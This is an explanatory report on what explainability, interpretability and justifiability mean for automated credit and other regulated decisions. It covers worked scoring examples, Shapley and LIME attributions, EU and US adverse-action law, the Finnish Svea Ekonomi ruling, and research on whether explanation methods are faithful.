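# Explainability, interpretability and justifiability in regulated AI decisions: what each term means and what it can guarantee

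## Three different questions about an automated decision

Lawmakers, regulators and researchers want the decisions that computers make or help to make to be explainable, interpretable and justifiable. Such decisions can determine whether a person gets a loan, a welfare payment, a phone contract or a donated organ. In the European Union, the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). It is much less clear what such an explanation has to contain, partly because people use the three terms interchangeably, even though a lender or a public office can have one of the properties in full and lack another altogether.

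Here, a *model* is a procedure that takes facts about a person (the *inputs*) and turns them into an *output*, usually a score, a category or a yes-or-no answer. That person is the *decision subject*. Someone can ask how the model works, why it gave a particular output, or whether the decision was right. *Interpretability* is the extent to which a person can follow how the model turns its inputs into an output. *Explainability* is the extent to which the decision subject, or anyone else who asks, can get the reasons for a particular output in a form they understand. *Justifiability* is the extent to which the people responsible can defend the decision, or the rule behind it, by legal, moral or professional standards.

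In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) also match "how" with interpretability and "why" with explainability, and they add that both properties are matters of degree. Official bodies define the terms differently, and NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two. The rest of this report uses the definitions given here.

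### A refusal, worked through

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, counting income and debt in thousands:

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 5 \text{ (only if the applicant has an old phone)}$$

The lender accepts anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 5 and an old phone scores 20 + 15 − 5 − 5 = 25, so the lender refuses the application.

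Anyone who can do the sum can follow this model. It meets even the strictest demand for transparency, *full explainability*, which requires that every output be traceable to the inputs and steps that produced it. The applicant can also understand an accurate explanation without algebra: without the phone penalty, the score would have been 30 and the lender would have approved the loan. But neither the formula nor the explanation establishes whether a lender may take five points off for an old phone. The answer has to come from somewhere else, such as credit law, discrimination law or evidence about phones and unpaid loans.

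The same formula illustrates different kinds of explanation. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour in general: each extra thousand of income adds half a point, each thousand of debt subtracts one point, and an old phone subtracts five. A *local explanation* covers one decision. A factor that affects scores in general may not change a particular decision. The phone makes no difference to the decision for an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 5, whose score is 50 even with the penalty, but it changes the decision for the applicant above.

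A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Here, any one of three changes would have done so: a newer phone, no debt, or an income of 40. Each is worth exactly five points. A lender who doesn't want to mention the phone penalty can truthfully write that an income of 40 would have been enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the method as finding the smallest change that would alter the output. That doesn't help much here, because there is no obvious way to compare ten thousand in income with a new phone, and somebody has to decide how.

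*Feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the output, and the shares depend on what the applicant is compared with. One possible reference is an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a newer phone, who scores exactly 30. Compared with that reference, our applicant loses five points on income, gains five on debt and loses five on the phone. Compared with someone who has the same income and debt but a newer phone, the phone accounts for the whole gap. Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, reports a similar finding: people rarely ask just why something happened, but why it happened rather than something else they had expected. For example, an applicant whose neighbour got the loan wants to know what differed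 between them.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold that inherently interpretable models are explainable, but Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) disagree in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*. They argue that a reasonably skilled user can follow a simple linear model, but that its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson until someone or another tool puts them into words. If explainability is relative to a particular person, as in the definition above, Gyevnar and colleagues have the stronger argument. A lender that publishes its formula on its website helps auditors a good deal, but it does very little for an applicant who doesn't understand what the 0.5 in the formula means.

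### When nobody can read the model

A *black box model* is one whose workings people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models whose owners keep them secret. If our lender kept the phone formula secret, it would be a black box until the lender published it. Publishing a deep neural network would leave it about as hard to follow as before, because it has thousands or billions of interacting parameters.

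For models like that, engineers turn to *post hoc explanations*, accounts of an output that a separate method produces after the fact, without making the model itself readable. Often the separate method is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The quality of such an account depends first on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches what the model actually did. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with giving the same answers. Suppose the lender's formula is secret, and an analyst looks only at past applicants who had a debt of 5 and an old phone. The analyst proposes that the lender accepts people with an income of 40 or more. For this group the rule agrees with the formula every time, but it leaves out debt and phone, so an applicant who relied on it would never learn of the penalty.

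Rudin gives a real case of the same kind: COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations. The simpler model was therefore poor evidence of how COMPAS computes its scores, though COMPAS may still be unfair. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

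### Explaining a decision and defending it

A faithful explanation is hard to achieve, but it still only describes what happened. Miller takes the distinction between explaining and justifying from a workshop survey, Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). Under this distinction, justifying a decision means showing why it is good, which one can do without describing the process that led to it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. One can defend the stop as lawful and safe without knowing how the software turned camera images into braking.

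Górski connects this idea to an older distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody came to a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). Judges give the parties reasons based on the facts and the legal sources, and nobody expects them to record the brain activity or moods that led to the ruling. Górski thinks borrowers should get similar reasons, and that a list of weights, however exact, doesn't provide them.

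Some lawyers distinguish explanation from justification differently from Miller. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as one that includes the explanation and adds an account of why the decision is right and just. Suppose the lender defends refusing our applicant by saying that an income of 30 is low for a loan of this size. That might be a good reason to refuse someone, but it cannot be what decided this case, because the lender's own formula accepts the same income and debt from a person with a newer phone. The lender's defence is a justification under Miller's definition, but it is incomplete under the legal one because it leaves out the age of the phone, which decided the case.

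The legal version is more useful for *contestability*, the extent to which an affected person can challenge a decision and have it corrected, because people can't object to a penalty they don't know about. Miller's version is useful in a different way, because it stops an accurate account of a rule from counting as a defence of it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car, and people who fully understood that rule would trust it less.

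### May a lender mark down an old phone?

The think tank CERRE considers almost exactly this case in *Towards an EU Regulatory Framework for AI Explainability* (2022). A model may lower a person's credit score because of the browser or computer they use. CERRE concludes that this may be an accurate explanation but will not be a valid justification. It gives little argument for that conclusion, and a lender could dispute it.

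The reply would start from data such as those in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018). The study covered about 270,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop that ships first and collects payment later, so each order works like a short loan. Customers with Android devices defaulted more often than customers with Apple devices, and the gap was as large as that between a median credit score and one at the 80th percentile. The study then combined ten such traces, including device type, email provider and time of day. Given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, the payer could be identified from the traces 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the credit bureau's score and 73.6% for the two together. The shop was already using the traces, along with the bureau score, to screen out customers with a predicted default rate above 10%.

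So a phone penalty is realistic, although the study compared operating systems, not the age of handsets. Prediction alone doesn't justify the penalty, though. Berg and colleagues point to earlier work in which owning an Apple device was one of the best signs of an income in the top quarter, and they read the device as a readily available stand-in for income. Our lender already knows the applicant's income, so it would have to show that the phone adds something beyond that. The German comparison can't show this because it compared phones with bureau scores, not with known incomes. Berg and colleagues also expect regulators to watch whether such traces stand in for characteristics that the law bars from credit scoring.

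The decision must also meet a legal standard. The Consumer Credit Directive, as Górski quotes it, requires lenders to judge a borrower on "relevant and accurate information" about earnings, spending and other "financial and economic circumstances", and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender could argue that having an old phone is an economic circumstance and that the default figures make it relevant. Necessity seems harder to show when the form already lists income and debt. The formula doesn't settle these points, and whether the invented lender meets the standard remains open.

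A Finnish tribunal had to answer a question of this kind in a case described in AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. In July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was buying building materials online. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company did not look at his income. It relied on a score that gave points for age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, according to how common poor credit records were in each group. When he asked the company to justify the decision, it first replied that no justification was needed.

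Once an official investigation had revealed the factors, the refusal was about as easy to explain as the one in the phone example. A woman or a Swedish speaker with otherwise the same details would have got the credit. The tribunal counted this against the lender, found multiple discrimination, and in March 2018 prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Men in Finland do default more often than women, so the group statistics had some basis, but this was not a defence. The company maintained that no outside body should define its credit criteria. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, has since told banks that they may use prohibited criteria only where the law itself provides a justification for treating people differently.

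The phone penalty most resembles the points the man lost for living in the countryside, because a phone, unlike gender or language, is not a protected characteristic. The tribunal rejected the use of his address on another ground, that nobody can infer a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistics. A lender with figures like the German ones would be better able to answer that objection.

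Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the same company to explain the automated decision to the applicant, as the European Data Protection Board reports in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Svea Ekonomi had to tell him what logic the decision followed, what part that logic played in the refusal and what the consequences were for him. The company could have fully complied with that order and still breached the tribunal's order.

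## Credit refusals in the United States: stating the principal reasons

Svea Ekonomi at first told its applicant that no justification was needed. An American lender could not lawfully have refused to give reasons. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal statute against discrimination in lending, and since then lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons, or at least tell them that they may ask for reasons. Lenders do this in an *adverse action notice*, which they must also give after closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit.

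Regulation B, which implements the statute, contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons, but no set number is required, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary does not require the lender to disclose its formula.

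A lender that takes five points off for an old phone would therefore have to list the phone in its notice whenever the penalty was a principal reason. Under the commentary, a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must likewise give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

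Other provisions require the reasons to reflect the decision the lender actually made. If an applicant passes the computer's scoring and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Many lenders also use a general credit score, and a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose the main factors that lowered it. Listing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score, and the lender may have refused for another reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026) read the rules as a legal demand for faithfulness.

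Congress had two main purposes in requiring lenders to explain credit refusals. Lenders should be less inclined to discriminate if they know they must give reasons, and applicants can use those reasons to improve their credit or point out a mistake. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out both purposes, quoting the Senate report and later court rulings. A single list of reasons has to serve both, but the reasons that best expose the lender's grounds may not be the ones that best help the applicant.

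### Reading reasons off a scorecard

For decades lenders have used scorecards, which award applicants points for each characteristic and add them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how a conventional scorecard gets its points. The developer sorts each characteristic into categories, such as bands of *utilisation* (the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using), and measures how common each category is among people who defaulted compared with people who didn't. A fitted coefficient then turns that measure into points. Everyone in the same band gets the same points, so a borrower using 85% of the limit gets the same utilisation points whether they have fifteen years of clean history or two years of history and recent missed payments.

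This makes reasons easy to find. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, and both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

$$\text{shortfall on a factor} = \text{average points in the comparison group} - \text{applicant's points}$$

The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group. That group can be either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

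The phone formula from earlier is a small scorecard, on which our applicant fell five points short. With some invented averages, the two methods come out like this:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 22 | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Debt | −5 | −10 | −5 | −4 | 1 |
| Phone | −5 | −1 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

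The applicant's largest shortfall is on income when compared with people who just passed, but on the phone, by half a point, when compared with all applicants. A lender that lists two reasons would name income and the phone either way, but one that lists a single reason could truthfully leave out the phone by choosing the group of people who just passed. The commentary forbids excluding any factor that was a principal reason, but a lender must choose a comparison group before it can tell which factors those are.

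### Sharing out the score of a complex model

In the phone formula, an old phone lowers any applicant's score by five points. Many newer credit models are not additive in this way. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, combine the outputs of many small decision trees, so high utilisation may lower one applicant's score a great deal and another's very little, depending on the rest of the record. The reasons for a refusal therefore can't be read from a fixed list of points. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) observe in a Wells Fargo paper, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, that finding the reasons is straightforward for an additive model but harder when inputs interact, even in a linear model.

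Their solution uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In a credit model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison person's score. The analyst starts with the comparison person's values and switches them to the applicant's one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. Each change depends on which inputs the analyst has already switched, so the analyst repeats the process in every possible order and averages the changes for each input. SHAP is a widely used family of methods that compute or estimate these averages.

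Suppose a model has two inputs, income and debt, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 40 or more. An average applicant scores 60. Our applicant scores 30. The analyst also runs the model on two hypothetical people. One has our applicant's income but average debt, and scores 50. The other has average income but our applicant's debt, and scores 55.

| Order of switching | Change from income | Change from debt |
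|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 to 50: −10 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Debt first | 55 to 30: −25 | 60 to 55: −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to the gap of −30, and income is the main reason. Switching income alone lowers the score by 10 points and switching debt alone lowers it by 5, so the other 15 points are lost only when low income and high debt occur together. The Shapley calculation assigns half of those 15 points to each input.

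For any number of inputs, the share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ runs over every group of inputs that leaves out $j$, including the empty group. $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so income's contribution is ½(50 − 60) + ½(30 − 55) = −17.5, as in the table.

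The number of mixtures doubles with every added input. Six inputs need 64 runs of the model for each comparison person, and thirty would need more than a billion, so analysts either group the inputs or estimate the result. Grouping also prevents some impossible records. Utilisation is a borrower's balance divided by the credit limit, so switching only one of the three would make them inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch all three together. The result can then show that revolving credit mattered in general without establishing whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, and somebody still has to choose the words for the notice.

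### The same refusal with a different main reason

Suppose the lender compares the same person with applicants who only just passed, and who score 45, instead of with the average applicant. The applicant's income combined with this group's debt gives a score of 42, the applicant's debt combined with this group's income gives 34, and the applicant's own score remains 30. Replacing the group's income with the applicant's first lowers the score by 3 points, and then replacing debt lowers it by 12. Replacing debt first lowers it by 11, and then replacing income lowers it by 4. Averaged over the two orders, income lowers the score by 3.5 points and debt by 11.5.

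Debt is now the main reason by a wide margin, although the applicant, the model and the refusal are unchanged. People who barely passed tend to have modest incomes themselves, so income accounts for little of the gap between them and our applicant. The new comparison also implies different advice. An applicant who cut their debt to this group's level would score 42 and get the loan, while one who raised their income to the group's level would score 34 and still be refused. Matching the average applicant on either debt or income would have been enough (50 or 55 points), but might have required a much bigger change.

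Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with people near the passing mark. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused rather than accepted, so the natural contrast is with someone who only just met the standard. Applicants also learn more from this comparison about where their application fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this choice, though Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The argument seems right to the extent that the notice is supposed to help applicants, but it doesn't determine a single answer, because people near the passing mark can have very different profiles.

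Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a refusal. They simulated credit records for which they knew the true risk of default, trained a gradient-boosted model on them and refused the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose those 50 either at random or by how similar the model's trees treated them to the applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered more in this experiment than the model's errors. The data are artificial, with interactions built in on purpose, so the 32% is not an estimate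 for real lenders.

One of their simulated applicants had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a large credit limit. When this applicant was compared with the random group, missed payments accounted for more than the whole gap, and revolving credit counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they were using only 27% of their limits on average, so revolving credit became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, but it illustrates a general property of the calculation, which gives a share of zero to any input that has the same value for the applicant and the comparison person. If our phone lender compared refused applicants only with successful applicants who also had old phones, the phone would never appear among the reasons.

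The commentary does not clearly rule out such comparisons. It accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either scorecard method, but it sets no test of similarity, and those two methods can give different results. A lender can choose among several defensible comparisons, and the applicant cannot know which one it chose.

Even with the comparison settled, the factors with the largest Shapley shares may not be the most useful ones to fix. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, a scale on which higher numbers mean a higher predicted risk of default. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilisation,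 so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet lowering utilisation would remove the full 4. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Factors can also be ranked by the effect of correcting each one alone, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this method fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns it to neither. Regulation B doesn't specify whether the "principal" reasons are the factors that account for the largest share of the gap or those the applicant would gain most by changing. Experiments on whether attribution methods recover a model's real reasons face a similar difficulty, because the experimenters must first decide what counts as a reason.

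### Two circulars, their withdrawal and the 2026 rule

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders are not exempt from giving reasons for a refusal when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. ECOA applies to every credit decision whatever the technology, and a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. It may use a complex model, including a black box, only if it can still give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A law that requires only an explanation can therefore put pressure on lenders to use more interpretable models.

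Regulation B includes a sample notice that lenders can copy. It lists 23 reasons, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and has a blank line for any others. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders against giving a vague reason by simply choosing the closest one on the list. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too broad, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or the goods.

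By the circular's reasoning, a lender that refuses credit because of the applicant's phone would have to name the phone in the notice. It could not write "income" instead, even if, like Berg and colleagues, it treated an Apple device as a proxy for high income.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*). The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives three general grounds: the CFPB now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody has a strong claim to rely on guidance that was never binding. The notice contains no specific objection to either circular and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily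 final".

The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, not the circulars, and the official commentary still requires accurate reasons based on factors that the lender actually scored. Much of the two circulars quoted those texts. They also applied the rules in more detail, through the profession and shopping examples and the warning about validating post hoc explanations. That guidance has lost official backing, but a court could probably reach the same results from the commentary. Enforcement has changed more than the law has. The CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and it pointed to the overlapping powers of other federal agencies and the states.

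In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the OCC, a federal bank supervisor, fails to deal with unexplained refusals. It called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). ECOA already requires banks to give those applicants reasons, whatever the guidance covers.

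A larger change followed on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" and states that ECOA does not recognise *disparate-impact* liability, meaning liability for a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October to stop the changes.

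The 2026 rule does not change the notice requirements, so the lender must still name the phone. It also keeps the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. But it removes one of the standards by which applicants could have judged the phone penalty. Suppose that old phones are more common among one ethnic group and that the penalty predicts nothing beyond what income already does. Under the old regulation, applicants could have argued that the penalty had a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification. Under the new one, they cannot make that argument unless the lawsuit succeeds or a court reads the statute differently.

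### What an applicant can do with a correct notice

If the lender has followed the rules, the applicant learns which scored factors counted most against them, according to the lender's method of comparison. Someone who has never missed a payment but whose notice cites delinquent credit obligations knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look. A woman whose notice truthfully gave her sex as a reason would have initial evidence for a discrimination case, and a lender that knows this has a reason not to use sex in its scoring.

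The applicant doesn't necessarily learn how much each factor mattered, what the lender compared them with, or what would have led to approval. They may not even learn whether their value for a factor was too high or too low. Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant with the missed payments had held credit for more than 24 years, yet compared with the random group, the age of the credit file was the second-largest factor against the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built their simulated model to treat young files as less risky when utilisation is high. A lender with such a model could write "length of credit history" in the notice and comply with the commentary, but almost any reader would take that to mean that the history was too short.

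A short list of reasons can also mislead an applicant who wants to reapply. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, warns that someone told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and fail again. It recommends that explanations of benefits decisions include every reason or mention that there are others. The commentary on Regulation B, by contrast, says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but it cites no evidence for this.

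Little is known about whether people understand these notices or use them to get credit later. Direct studies are hard to find, even though the duty is half a century old and partly meant to educate. The nearest evidence concerns invented feedback on loans. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reports a study in which people saw a bank's decision and two possible comments on it, and were asked which would be more useful to the customer. In one scenario, the bank has refused a 57-year-old. The shorter comment says that the bank would have refused even a much smaller loan, and the longer one adds "because your Age is 57". According to the paper's subtitle, people prefer such elaborated explanations. That is some reason to think that a bare factor such as "length of residence" leaves readers wanting more, but a preference between two comments doesn't establish that anyone understood a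 real notice or acted on it.

One reason in the scenario should also worry a lender, because ECOA prohibits discrimination by age, although it lets lenders consider age in certain scoring systems. A customer might well find the longer comment more useful, partly because it reveals something to object to. The CFPB noted in a footnote to its 2023 circular that a lender can disclose a factor properly and still break the law by using it.

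According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes. This would make refusals easier to contest when the lender has its facts wrong. For example, an applicant wrongly recorded as owning an old phone could find the entry and have it changed, but an applicant who really owns one would have nothing to correct.

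## Experiments on whether explanation methods report a model's real reasons

In a refusal notice, a lender has to name the factors it actually scored, and if its model is a black box, it needs a post hoc method to find them. Testing whether the method finds the right ones is hard because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check against. Researchers have instead compared methods with one another, tried them on models simple enough to read, and checked whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a slightly different applicant. Applicants care about the last test, and the most popular methods have mostly done badly on it.

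### Fitting a straight line to one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain a decision by any model because it only needs to run the model, not read it. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. For a text, the copies leave out random words. For a table of numbers, they can shift the numbers a little. LIME then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those outputs. With a single input this is a straight line. The fitted model $g$ is the one that minimises

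$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for the altered copy $z$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original input $x$. The weights in $g$ are the explanation.

Suppose a lender likes applicants to use some of their credit limit but not most of it. Its score depends on utilisation $u$, in per cent, and the passing mark is 40:

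$$\text{score} = 20 + u - \frac{u^2}{100}$$

An applicant who uses 10% of the limit scores 29, so the lender refuses. Near 10%, the score rises by 0.8 for each extra percentage point, and LIME would return a line with that slope.

| Utilisation | Model's score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 20% | 36 | 37 |
| 30% | 41 | 45 |
| 50% | 45 | 61 |
| 90% | 29 | 93 |

The line is nearly right at 20% but absurd at 90%, where the model gives the same score that led to the refusal. The line can be wrong even after a small step. It shows 24% as just enough for the loan, but the model gives a score of 38, so the lender would refuse again.

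The slope also depends on how far the altered copies spread. If the analyst spread them evenly from 0 to 100% and gave them equal weight, the rise and the fall would cancel out and the best line would be flat. The applicant would then be told that utilisation doesn't matter. Both lines are correct fits, and nothing in the model determines which neighbourhood to use. Because the copies are generated randomly, two runs can also produce different lines. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

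Ribeiro and colleagues recognized the first problem, that a model may curve so sharply near a decision that no straight line represents it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. They also tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words to classify a product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered, which is a good result, but readable models need LIME the least.

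### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six explanation methods on the same predictions in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates the Shapley shares used for credit refusals. The other four use the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input increases slightly. The data covered defendants scored by COMPAS, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

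For the news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. The methods agreed less on the German loan data, which has 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches of an image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while the pixel rankings from two gradient methods were practically uncorrelated (0.001).

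Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the phone formula from the first section, a point of debt changes the score by 1 and a point of income by 0.5, so a gradient ranks debt first. Multiplying each rate by the applicant's own figures gives 5 points for debt and 15 for income, which puts income first. Both rankings are accurate. The gradient methods showed a similar split on the COMPAS data. The two that measure only the rate agreed with each other, as did the two that also use the size of the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The methods therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. An applicant who receives one ranking has no way to tell whether it reflects only the rates or also the size of the inputs.

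Specialists also have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often met such disagreements. In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying because people would reject the explanations they need most, those showing that a model relies on something nobody would guess.

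Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure, the study's most striking, is weaker than it looks because it appears to rest on only the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements at work. About seven of them had personal rules and five had no answer.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. A lender using such a model would face fewer conflicting explanations of the same decision, but the agreement wouldn't show that the explanation helps an applicant predict the model's decisions.

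### A correct share that doesn't reveal what to change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods, it often doesn't. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the gap between this person's output and the average output of a comparison group:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the comparison group}$$

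An explanation method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference point to the person's input values. The theorem does not cover LIME.

Even a model with one input shows the difficulty. Our applicant has an income of 30 and scores 30, while the comparison group, whose incomes are all above 60, scores 50 on average. Because income is the only input, completeness fixes its share at 30 − 50 = −20. Two models can both fit this description, yet raising the applicant's income to 35 would increase the score to 40 in the first and reduce it to 20 in the second. The applicant sees −20 in both cases and would naturally conclude that more income helps.

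The theorem extends this to any number of inputs under two conditions. The comparison group must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the model must be flexible enough to bend outside it, as ordinary neural networks are. Then for any share, and any way the output might respond to an input near the applicant, some possible model has both. Someone who tries to tell two responses apart from the share alone faces the limit

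$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

*Sensitivity* is the chance of recognising one response when the model has it, and *specificity* is the chance of recognising the other. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the share is guaranteed to do better.

This worst case involves models designed to fool people, but explanations can also fail on models trained in the ordinary way. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. They tested whether the shares showed in which direction to change an input, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, though not on images. The experiments used small networks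 and standard test datasets, not lenders' systems.

The share of −20 is still correct as arithmetic, because the applicant scores 20 below the group, but it doesn't show what the score would be if the applicant's income were 35. Anyone with access to the model can find that out by entering 35. More general questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

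### Work from 2025 and 2026

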